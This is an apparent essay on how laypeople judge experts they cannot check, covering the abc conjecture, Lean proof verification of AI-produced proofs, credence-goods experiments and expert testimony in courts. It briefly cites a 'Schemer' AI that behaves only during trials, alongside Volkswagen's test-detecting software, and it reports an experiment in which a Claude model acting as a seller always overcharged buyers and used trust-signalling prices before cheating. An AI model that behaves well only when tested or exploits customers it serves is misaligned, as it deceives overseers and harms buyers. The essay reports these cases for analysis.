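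One reason to side with Coady is that followers usually choose whom to follow. Suppose nine mathematicians each compare several specialists and decide to rely on the same one. They will then repeat whatever she says about a particular proof. Their agreement still helps the hirer, who doesn't know how reliable she is and would learn nothing from it otherwise, because being chosen by nine competent people is evidence that she is good. People who chose to follow a guru for his charm provide no such evidence.

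Coady thinks there is an important truth behind Goldman's principle, which he illustrates with economists' work on *information cascades*. In a cascade, people reasonably ignore their own evidence because of what others have already said. Suppose experts announce their opinions one after another, and each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. The first two say that a proof is correct. A third expert whose own evidence suggests a mistake should still agree with them, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Every later expert is in the same position.

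All ten experts then agree, though none of them followed anyone blindly. Their agreement reflects only the first two experts' evidence, which gives odds of about 5.4 to 1 instead of 4,800 to 1. A hirer can reduce this problem by asking each expert for an opinion before they hear the others'.

### The abc conjecture

Mathematicians have disagreed for years about whether Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University has proved the *abc* conjecture. It concerns whole numbers *a* and *b* that share no prime factor, and their sum *c*. It compares *c* with the product of the different prime numbers that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. For 4 + 9 = 13, the product is 2 × 3 × 13 = 78, which is much larger than 13. Occasionally the product is smaller than *c*, as with 1 + 8 = 9, where it is 2 × 3 = 6. The conjecture is that, for any fixed power above 1, such as 1.01, *c* exceeds the product raised to that power in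 only a finite number of cases.

In 2012 Mochizuki released four papers in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. He had an excellent record, and in the 1990s had proved an important conjecture by Alexander Grothendieck. But hardly anyone could follow the new work. Peter Woit (2017), in *Latest on abc*, estimated that a reader had to read nearly 500 pages to reach the crucial step. One theorem took five and a half pages to state, and its proof was essentially that it followed from the definitions. A few people close to Mochizuki said they understood the argument, but they had little success explaining it to others.

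Experts don't always react to a difficult proof this way. Inference (2019) points out that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained a mistake, yet number theorists could confidently say it was groundbreaking. A layperson could have relied on their judgment before anyone had finished checking the details.

In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto to discuss the proof with Mochizuki. They concluded that it broke down at a step called Corollary 3.12. Scholze won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, later that year. Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had misunderstood him by treating some objects as identical when his theory keeps them separate.

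In 2020 a journal run by Mochizuki's own institute, with Mochizuki as chief editor, announced that it would publish the papers. Woit's 2020 post, also called *Latest on abc*, quotes Scholze as saying that his judgement had not changed. The number theorist Kiran Kedlaya, who had spent years trying to verify the proof, thought the community's opinion hadn't changed much either. Joshi (2025) takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*. He finds an important omission in Mochizuki's account but claims to have a broader theory that includes Mochizuki's as a special case.

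In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) describes a vicious cycle in which mathematicians won't study his papers seriously unless they are confident the theory is correct, but can't get that confidence without studying the papers. He hopes to break the cycle by writing the argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In April 2026 his group was still early in the first of five stages.

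Another group, Project LANA, has been trying to do the same. Its leader, Fumiharu Kato, had written a popular book sympathetic to Mochizuki's theory. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) records that the project released an interim report in July 2026. The team had found that the final inequality depends on a condition they could not prove.

Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, concludes that LANA found a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix had said there was a problem, and that the journal had published an incomplete proof. A reader replied by quoting LANA's report, which describes the problem differently than Scholze and Stix did. The LANA team agrees that the argument would fail if it took the form Scholze and Stix described, but doesn't think it has to take that form. The team calls the missing condition "not manifestly false".

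A layperson can't settle this by comparing records or honours, because both sides have excellent ones. Counting the experts on each side is also risky. Many of Mochizuki's supporters learned the theory from him or his colleagues, while many of the doubters may be relying on Scholze and Stix. The LANA report is better evidence than another doubter's opinion, because the people who wrote it had studied the argument in detail and their leader had good reason to hope that it worked. They also disagreed with Scholze and Stix, which suggests that they weren't just copying them.

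So a layperson can reasonably believe that the published papers don't contain a complete proof, while leaving open whether somebody could fill the gap and whether the conjecture is true. An incomplete proof would be a poor reason to doubt that Mochizuki is a mathematician. A hirer could still point to the theorems he proved in the 1990s, which other mathematicians accept.

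## When can the result be checked without understanding the work?

Laypeople who can't follow the *abc* dispute have to judge the people in it, but anyone who remembers long multiplication can check in a minute whether 83 × 97 is 8,051. Starting from 8,051 and finding those two factors takes longer. The obvious method is to divide by each prime number in turn, and 83 is the 23rd prime, so the first 22 attempts fail. Someone might notice instead that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), but the person checking the answer doesn't need to know this trick.

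In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a talk about the number 2⁶⁷ − 1. As Eric Temple Bell later told the story, Cole calculated its value on the blackboard as 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. He then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287, got the same number, and sat down without speaking. Finding the two factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". A patient layperson could have followed the whole lecture, but Dr Fox could not have given it unless somebody had told him the factors.

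Computer scientists study this gap between finding and checking. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. For example, the number 83 is a certificate that 8,051 has a factor other than 1 and itself. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP cannot be solved quickly, but no one has proved it.

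The definition guarantees a certificate only when the answer is "yes". A head teacher can read through a timetable and see that no class is in two rooms at once. If a consultant reports that no such timetable exists, there may be no short way to confirm it.

A layperson can't check most of a mathematics professor's work without understanding it. Professors decide which questions are worth years of effort, tell students that an idea is hopeless, and judge other people's papers. Proofs are hard for a layperson to check too. Although each step should follow from earlier ones, mathematicians leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, so checking a published proof takes much of the knowledge that went into writing it.

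### Paying for results alone

A buyer who can reliably check the outcome may not need to identify an expert. She can announce a reward, let anybody try, and pay whoever succeeds. This works only if she can state the goal in advance, a layperson can tell when it has been met, and she can tolerate failed attempts.

Repairing a car usually meets all three conditions. Heart surgery fails the last one, since the patient can't let several applicants try and pay the one who succeeds. Mathematical research normally fails the first, and often the second too, because nobody knows in advance which theorems will turn out to be worth having. (Whether research on AI safety could meet them is disputed.)

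In 1714 the British Parliament offered a reward of this kind for a way to find longitude at sea. Sailors could work out how far north or south they were, but not how far east or west, and ships ran aground as a result. The Longitude Act promised £10,000 for a method accurate to one degree, £15,000 for two-thirds of a degree and £20,000 for half a degree. The test was a voyage from Britain to the West Indies.

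A good enough clock would solve the problem. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a navigator who knows the time at home and can see when it is noon on the ship can calculate the longitude from the difference. To stay within half a degree, or two minutes, over a six-week voyage, the clock could gain or lose no more than about three seconds a day, on a rolling ship and in changing temperatures.

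John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, spent decades on the problem of finding longitude at sea. In 1761 his son William sailed for Jamaica with Harrison's fourth timekeeper, a large watch now called H4. The Harrisons calculated that it was about five seconds slow after 81 days. The Board of Longitude, which administered the reward, objected that nobody knew Jamaica's longitude accurately enough, and that the Harrisons hadn't declared beforehand how much the watch normally gained or lost each day.

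For a second trial in 1764, astronomers went ahead to Barbados and fixed its longitude by observing Jupiter's moons. After 47 days, the error of Harrison's watch, H4, was 39 seconds, or about 10 nautical miles, well within the 30 allowed for the top reward. But in 1765 Parliament passed an Act splitting the £20,000. Harrison would get half once he had explained the watch and handed over his timekeepers, and the rest only when other people could make watches like it. He received the first half that year. In 1773, after Harrison, then 80, had appealed to George III, Parliament gave him another £8,750.

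The reward did make failure affordable, since Parliament owed nothing for the many schemes that didn't work. Judging success still took experts, because somebody had to determine the longitude of Barbados. But most of the trouble came from the goal. The Act required a method that was "practicable and useful at sea", and the trial tested one watch. Harrison thought he had won when the watch passed, but the Board wanted something it could put on every ship, and the watch had taken one man years to build. The Board's point was reasonable, but the detailed terms came after H4 had passed the test. It also didn't help that Nevil Maskelyne, one of the astronomers sent to Barbados, favoured a rival method based on the moon's position.

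Mathematics prizes usually avoid such quarrels by not relying on a test that non-experts could apply. The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offers $1 million for solving each of seven "Millennium Prize Problems". According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the institute won't consider a solution until it has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it.

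### What a proof assistant checks

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs written out in full in a formal language. Lean, which Mochizuki's group is using for its work on the *abc* conjecture, is one of these. A very easy theorem, that two even numbers add up to an even number, shows how it works:

1. The author writes a definition: a number *n* is even if *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*.
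2. The author writes the statement: if *a* and *b* are even, so is *a* + *b*.
3. The author writes the proof: *a* is 2*k* and *b* is 2*m*, so *a* + *b* is 2(*k* + *m*).
4. Lean expands this into elementary steps, including those a human would skip, such as the rule for taking the 2 outside the bracket.
5. A small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something it has already checked. A single bad step makes the whole check fail.

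The author's reputation and manner don't affect whether Lean accepts a proof. A layperson can test Lean by claiming that 83 × 97 is 8,052 and watching the check fail, much as Eldredge tested a journal by submitting a nonsense paper.

Suppose the author mistypes the definition as *n* = 3*k*. The same proof works with 3 in place of 2, so the kernel accepts it. But the theorem is now about multiples of three, and Lean can't detect the mistake because it has no access to what the author meant by "even". An author can also add an extra axiom or use the keyword *sorry* in place of a missing proof. Lean reports both, so they do no harm as long as somebody checks the report.

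The largest test of this method so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as admitting that he hadn't yet mastered the surrounding mathematics, so in effect he was partly relying on the check himself.

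A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of definitions and theorems in Lean.) They had checked four things:

- **The statement.** Mathlib contains a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted.
- **The code.** Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same exported proof.
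- **The match.** Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Without this comparison, an altered definition could hide somewhere in the 17 million lines.
- **The proof.** Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted it.

The extra checkers are useful because kernels can have faults. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. A second opinion likewise counts for more when the second expert hasn't copied the first. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recorded that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that one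 independent checker checked all of it in under 28 minutes. He ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool built on the model that had helped write the proof, so it matters that other people repeated them.

A layperson still has to trust experts here, but for much less. An expert must confirm that a short statement and the definitions it uses mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The statement was also in Mathlib before Alpöge announced his proof, so the test was fixed in advance, the condition that caused so much trouble over longitude.

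A committee of five physicists divided the work in a similar way when it assessed another of OpenAI's results, a proof that the equations of Yang-Mills theory have a sound mathematical basis. Physicists use the theory to describe subatomic particles. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee checked that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem, but said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

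Lean also can't show whether a theorem is new or worth proving. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, replied that "open" only meant he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found answers other people had already published. A formal check of those answers would have passed without revealing the mistake.

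The hirer could now ask each applicant for a Lean proof of some theorem that mathematicians want, and could watch Lean check it without understanding any of it. Ten years ago, a proof that passed would have been excellent evidence that the applicant was a mathematician. Today an applicant could get the proof from an AI system, just as Max gets his answers from Andrew in Grundmann's example. The proof would still be correct, but the applicant might not be a mathematician.

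### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, from a model it hadn't released. Free Press Journal reports in *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* that they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and that it is supplying Lean versions of "many of the proofs". Free Press Journal also reports OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean version could contain issues.

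Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The title gives 719 because OpenAI withdrew three of the original 722 manuscripts the day after the release. One had a sign error, a plus where there should have been a minus or the reverse, and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that the company also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. That makes 17 of 722, or 2.4%, but this counts only the problems found in the first day or so, so it is a poor guide to how many errors remain.

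Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI discovered the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. According to Infobae, Sutherland expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results that have no Lean version, which are the majority.

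For those manuscripts, mathematicians are back to judging by reading, and some don't want to. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of these texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those supposedly solved and couldn't understand the paper. Hardy had only an evening's worth of Ramanujan's formulas to consider, but there are hundreds of these papers, and bad writing doesn't reliably show which are wrong.

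Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that its model failed to solve. These failures make no difference to a theorem that has passed a proper Lean check, but they matter for the unchecked results, because how far a reader should trust those depends on how often the model produces a convincing proof that turns out to be wrong. A list of unsolved problems would help readers judge this only if it showed which attempts had looked successful.

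### When the code and the paper differ

A month earlier, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI had announced a solution to one of the Clay institute's problems. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or its speed in the equations can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. OpenAI's system produced a proof that a blowup can happen, both as a paper and in Lean. On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result.

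The result needs some interpretation. OpenAI's fluid blows up with the help of an outside force, a bit like stirring. The Clay institute's official problem allows this, but someone who had read only the headlines wouldn't know that the version without a force was still open. Three days after the announcement, the institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a blowup without any force, but hadn't yet released a data file that others needed to check it.

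In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that the two don't contain the same proof (*Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, 2026). At one point in the paper, OpenAI claims to control a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function (a derivative is a rate of change), but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound from the paper's, by a different argument.

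They use school algebra to illustrate the problem. They took a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and wrote a wrong proof that begins by factoring the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². Putting in *x* = 0 exposes the mistake, since the original expression gives 1 and the factored one gives −1. They then asked OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to turn this proof into Lean. The model found the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned code that Lean correctly accepted, even though the written proof was still wrong.

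Bastounis and his colleagues argue that the Lean code can't show that OpenAI's paper is right, though they don't claim the paper is wrong. They also prove that faithful translation from ordinary mathematical language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result is about translating all possible texts, so experts can still compare one particular paper with its code. Hansen himself thinks the code contains a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

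A buyer who only wants to know whether the equations allow a blowup can rely on the code, once experts have confirmed its final statement. But if she wants mathematicians to learn a new method from the paper and use it elsewhere, somebody still has to read the paper. A layperson who heard that "the proof has been checked in Lean" would probably assume the check met both needs.

The check also doesn't establish who deserves credit. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on related equations and alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

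### Passing the test and failing later

Multiplying 83 by 97 fully tests the claim that their product is 8,051, so no later discovery will overturn the result. Most outcome checks test only a sample of what the buyer wants, such as two voyages out of the thousands a navy will make. Suppose a watch has a fault that ruins one voyage in 100, at random. Two trials would miss the fault 98% of the time, and a buyer would need about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

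A test can also leave out the conditions that matter. In February 1878 a government inspector ran heavy locomotives over the new railway bridge across the Tay in Scotland and was satisfied with how it held up. On 28 December 1879 the middle of the bridge collapsed in a gale while a train was crossing, killing everyone on board. The inquiry found that the designer had made no special allowance for wind. Only an engineer would have known beforehand that the bridge should be tested in a storm. Buyers never discover some other faults at all, which is why credence goods need different safeguards.

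More trials help with a random fault, and better-chosen trials would have helped with the bridge. Neither is enough if the producer can tell when it is being tested, like the Schemer in Cotra's story, who behaves until the trial period ends. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American law allowed. Repeating the official test would never have revealed this. Researchers at West Virginia University found the high emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

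## How do markets and courts cope when laypeople must choose?

People regularly pay experts whose work they can't judge, and some experts take advantage of this. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term *credence good* for what such experts sell. Economists already had names for *search goods*, such as clothes, which buyers can inspect before they pay, and *experience goods*, such as wine, which buyers can judge once they have drunk it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, use car repairs to explain three ways of cheating a buyer who knows less than the seller:

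- In *overtreatment*, the mechanic replaces more parts than the car needs.
- In *undertreatment*, the mechanic does too little, and the customer pays for a car that still doesn't work properly.
- In *overcharging*, the mechanic does the right repair but bills for extra work, such as a new filter he never fitted.

Drivers usually notice when a mechanic does too little, because the car still doesn't work. Buyers of some other credence goods never notice anything wrong. Someone eating tinned tuna, for example, can't taste whether the fishermen harmed dolphins. The best-known experiments study the easier kind, where buyers learn whether their problem is fixed but not whether a cheaper treatment would have been enough.

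### A market in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students play buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or serious, and only the seller could find out which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and cured only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and cured both. A cure was worth 10 points to the buyer. Sellers posted a price for each treatment, and buyers then decided whether to trade. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points.

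If sellers are purely selfish and no rules restrain them, nobody should trade. The seller would always give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. That would cure the buyer half the time, so the buyer would get 5 points on average, minus the price. Prices were whole numbers, so the buyer would beat the 1.6 points from staying out only at a price of 3 or less. But a seller who charges 3 makes a profit of 1, and would also do better by staying out.

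The economists tested two rules that should fix this. Under *liability*, sellers had to cure the problem, but could still give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Under *verifiability*, buyers could see which treatment they had received, so sellers had to charge the right price for it, but could still give the wrong treatment. Verifiability should work because a seller can post prices of 6 and 10 and earn a profit of 4 on either treatment. A buyer who sees these prices and knows the costs can tell that the seller has nothing to gain by cheating.

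| Rules | Buyers who traded | Serious problems given the cheap treatment | Share of possible gains from trade achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | ruled out | 84% |
| Both | 82% | ruled out | 81% |

Liability worked, but verifiability didn't, because sellers only posted prices that gave equal profits on both treatments about 4% of the time. They most often charged 6 and 8, which earned them 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one. Half the buyers traded anyway, and buyers in this market averaged about 1.1 points per round, less than they would have got by staying out. Under liability alone, sellers who gave the cheap treatment charged for the expensive one 75% of the time, but buyers were always cured and averaged 2.1 points.

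Reputation helped less than one might expect. When buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds and no other rule applied, trade rose from 45% to 63% and overcharging fell from 88% to 62%, but sellers still undertreated 56% of serious problems. A dishonest seller could keep a good reputation for a while by luck, because the cheap treatment always cures a minor problem, so a buyer who has one learns nothing from being cured. Competition lowered prices and attracted more buyers, but with no rules sellers undertreated 73% of serious problems.

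Sellers also varied a lot. With no rules, 13 of the 48 sellers gave the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one in every round, while about as many gave the right treatment every time. A buyer who could tell these two groups apart would hardly need rules.

In the laboratory, the computer enforced liability perfectly, and buyers learned immediately whether they were cured. Someone hiring a mathematics professor could write a contract that promised a refund for false theorems, but would not know when to claim the refund.

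### Taxis, computers and teeth

Economists have also tested real sellers. Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues (2013) sent assistants on 348 taxi rides in Athens. Some posed as locals, some as Greeks from out of town and some as foreigners. Drivers apparently adapted their cheating to what each passenger couldn't check. They took passengers who seemed not to know the city on longer detours, and passengers who seemed not to know how fares worked were about 15 percentage points more likely to get a manipulated bill. Whether the passenger looked rich made no clear difference.

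Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter (2016) planted a fault in computers and took them to repair shops in Austria. The average bill was about €70, but more than 80% higher when the customer mentioned that an insurer would pay. Most of the difference came from unnecessary parts and exaggerated working hours. The economists knew what was wrong with each computer, so they could measure the cheating without relying on another repairer's opinion. A customer could run the same test by loosening a cable before visiting the shop.

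In Zurich, Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel (2020) sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and about 28% of them recommended treatment. All the dentists were licensed, so licensing didn't prevent this. Dentists with spare capacity were more likely to recommend unnecessary treatment, and a patient might be able to spot them by how soon they offer an appointment. Appearing well informed didn't get the patient significantly better advice.

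Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, mentions a later field experiment with a similar result. Customers who could diagnose the problem themselves did no better, though online ratings helped. Knowing a little about the subject may protect buyers only when they can use that knowledge to catch the seller cheating. A passenger who knows the way can object as soon as the taxi takes a wrong turn, but a patient who has read about tooth decay still can't read the X-ray to check the dentist's diagnosis.

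### Asking what the expert has to gain

According to the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, people should accept someone's judgement over their own when they know that person is an expert and have good reason to trust the person's sincerity. Guerrero asks what people should do when they lack good reason for that trust, as they usually do when the person recommending a treatment is also selling it.

An expert's financial interests are often much easier to understand than their subject. A patient who knows no medicine can still ask how the doctor is paid, and how a doctor is paid can affect treatment. Dulleck and colleagues cite research showing that the rate of caesarean births responds to how much more insurers pay for them than for normal births. In Japan, where many doctors also sell the drugs they prescribe, prescriptions depend partly on the doctor's profit on each drug.

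When an expert stands to gain from a sale, advice to buy can be weaker evidence and advice not to buy stronger evidence. Suppose half of a dentist's patients need a filling, and the dentist recommends one to 95% of those who need it and 28% of those who don't. A recommendation to have a filling then has a likelihood ratio of 95/28, about 3.4, and raises the chance that the patient needs one from 50% to 77%. Advice against a filling has a likelihood ratio of 72/5, about 14, in favour of not needing one, and raises the chance that the patient doesn't need one from 50% to 94%.

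Another way to use experts' interests is to look at what they buy for themselves. Dulleck and colleagues mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven major operations. Doctors' families may be healthier, but they may also be better at refusing operations they don't need. Asking a surgeon "Would you have this operation yourself?" is less informative, because a dishonest surgeon can say yes.

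Buyers can also pay one expert to diagnose the problem and another to treat it. A diagnostician who earns the same fee whatever the diagnosis has no reason to invent a problem, unless the second expert pays a commission. But the buyer pays twice, and the second expert may know less about the case. One study of heart disease that Dulleck and colleagues cite found that combining diagnosis and treatment raised costs but, under some conditions, also improved health.

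A second opinion can help even if both experts sell the treatment. In a laboratory experiment in 2016, Mimra, Alexander Rasch and Waibel found that sellers recommended less unnecessary treatment when buyers could consult someone else. If 28% of dentists recommend treatment that a patient doesn't need, as the Zurich figures suggest, the chance that two dentists picked at random both recommend it is 0.28 × 0.28, or about 8%. The patient shouldn't tell the second dentist what the first one said.

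This caution also leads patients to refuse more of the fillings they need. If each dentist recognises 95% of necessary fillings, both will recommend only about 90% of them. A patient who requires both dentists to agree will then refuse about one necessary filling in ten, instead of one in twenty.

Knowing what the applicants want is less useful when hiring a mathematician, because all hundred want the salary, competent or not. The hirer could still separate diagnosis from treatment by paying a mathematician who doesn't want the job a flat fee to rank the applicants. This would remove one motive for bad advice, but the hirer would still need to know that the adviser was competent.

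### When the seller is an AI system

Erlei ran a one-round version of the laboratory market online to see how people would deal with AI sellers. In some groups, human buyers faced human sellers. In others, they faced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, playing on behalf of a person who would keep its earnings. The model was told to care only about that person's payoff. In one version it received no other information, and in two others it also received data from 300 earlier decisions, made either by AI systems or by people.

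With no rules, 66% of buyers approached a human seller, compared with 44% to 50% for AI sellers. Buyers had reason to be wary, because the AI always gave the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. Human sellers overcharged in only 15% to 20% of their choices, although about 30% of these sellers meant to cheat at least one buyer.

Groups of four buyers earned an average total of 7.4 points with human sellers. With AI sellers, they earned between −0.8 and 3.6, less than the 6.4 they would have earned by staying out of the market. The AI sellers earned more than the human ones, which would give businesses a reason to use them.

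Under verifiability, the version of the AI that had seen human decisions posted prices of 4 and 8, which gave it the same profit on both treatments. Human buyers seem to have taken this as a sign that it had no reason to cheat, and 67% approached it, about as many as approached a human seller. It then gave everyone the cheap treatment, though it gained nothing by doing so. Such prices had been a useful cue with human sellers, but they were not with this AI, which had learned to set them without learning to treat buyers honestly.

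About 78% of buyers were willing to approach a seller who was liable for curing them, whether the seller was a person or an AI system.

In a further experiment, human sellers could let the AI choose for them, and most did. When they could also set its goal, many told it to maximise the total payoff of buyer and seller instead of the seller's profit alone. If buyers could see these goals, they preferred sellers who had chosen the total payoff, and the market did better than one with only human sellers. This gain disappeared when the goals were hidden.

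This could be an advantage of AI sellers, because a person can't give a customer a readable copy of their motives. But buyers in the experiment could trust that the goal they saw was the one the AI had. Outside it, a company could publish one instruction and use another, and Erlei thinks some regulation may be necessary before buyers can rely on such disclosures. The results also come from a single older model, and newer models may behave differently under the same instructions.

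### Asking a jury to choose between doctors

Legal liability depends on somebody deciding whether the seller did the job properly. If a patient sues a surgeon, people who know no surgery usually make that decision, after hearing surgeons hired by each side disagree.

In 1901, Learned Hand, later one of the most admired judges in the United States, complained in the *Harvard Law Review* that courts call experts because jurors lack the relevant experience, and then ask those same jurors to decide which expert is right. He wanted neutral experts to advise the jury on the general scientific principles involved.

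American courts mostly took a different approach and let judges keep some experts away from the jury. At his 1922 murder trial in Washington, James Frye wanted to call a psychologist who had tested him with an early lie detector based on blood pressure. The trial judge refused, and in *Frye v. United States* (1923) the appeals court upheld the refusal because the method had not gained "general acceptance" in its field.

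Under this test, a judge has to decide what the relevant specialists think of a lie detector, not whether it works. But the judge still has to choose which specialists count. Lie-detector examiners may accept a method that most psychologists reject, just as astrologers accept astrology. The test can also exclude a good method for years because it is new.

In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced the Frye test in federal courts. Two families had sued the drug company Merrell Dow, claiming that a medicine for morning sickness had caused their children's birth defects. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, the court told judges to decide for themselves whether an expert's methods were reliable, and suggested that they ask:

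- whether anyone can test the theory, and has done so;
- whether other scientists have reviewed and published the work;
- how often the method gives wrong answers;
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

General acceptance therefore became one consideration among several. In 1999 the court extended the judge's duty to experts who aren't scientists, such as an engineer testifying about a burst tyre. Some states, including New York, still use the Frye test.

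Rule 702, the main federal rule on experts, now requires that testimony help the jury, rest on enough facts, come from reliable methods and apply those methods reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment spelled out that whoever calls the expert must persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets these conditions. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explains that many courts had been leaving the conditions for the jury to weigh, when the judge should have decided them first.

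### Can judges and jurors spot bad science?

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who disagreed with part of the Daubert decision, wrote that he didn't know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its "falsifiability", and suspected that some other judges wouldn't either. (A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong.) Sophia Gatowski and colleagues (2001) tested his suspicion by surveying 400 state judges. The judges overwhelmingly supported the role Daubert had given them, but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability and 4% error rates.

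Most of the judges did understand peer review and general acceptance. Both concern how other scientists have reacted to the work, so a layperson can learn about them without following the science. Daubert also required judges to assess the scientific methods, which they found difficult.

A judge can use an error rate without understanding the method, provided someone has measured it properly. In 2011 Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 169 fingerprint examiners pairs of prints whose sources the researchers knew. The examiners wrongly matched prints from different people about 0.1% of the time, and wrongly ruled out a match 7.5% of the time. A judge with no training in fingerprints can see that the second mistake was far more common. But the judge still has to understand what an error rate is and ask whether the test resembled real casework.

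Jurors also struggle to recognise weak studies. Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and Gabriel Nuñez (2009) asked 248 people eligible for jury service to read about a simulated child sexual abuse trial. A defence expert described his own study of witnesses' memory and suggestibility. Some participants read about a sound study, and others read about a version with one flaw: no control group, a second factor that varied along with the one under study, or a researcher whose expectations could have influenced the results. Participants rated only the version with no control group as worse than the sound study.

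When the science is hard to follow, jurors may rely on the expert's credentials instead. Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel (1996) showed mock jurors a video of a trial about whether an industrial chemical had made someone ill. Better credentials made the expert more persuasive when the testimony was in complicated language, but made little difference when it was in simple language. Relying on credentials is sensible for a layperson, but it doesn't help much when lawyers on both sides have hired professors.

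Opposing experts may not expose weak science as well as lawyers hope. In a 2008 experiment by Lora Levett and Kovera, hearing an opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, but did not help them distinguish a valid study from a flawed one. A debate, whether between people or AI systems, may likewise fail to show a lay judge who is right.

### Is the choice arbitrary?

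The legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that an expert's demeanour is a poor guide, made a broader argument against lay decisions about science in 1998. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A court's decision is legitimate only if the court has good reason to think its conclusions are true. Brewer calls this requirement "intellectual due process".
2. When scientific experts disagree, a judge or juror who isn't a scientist often has to believe one of them.
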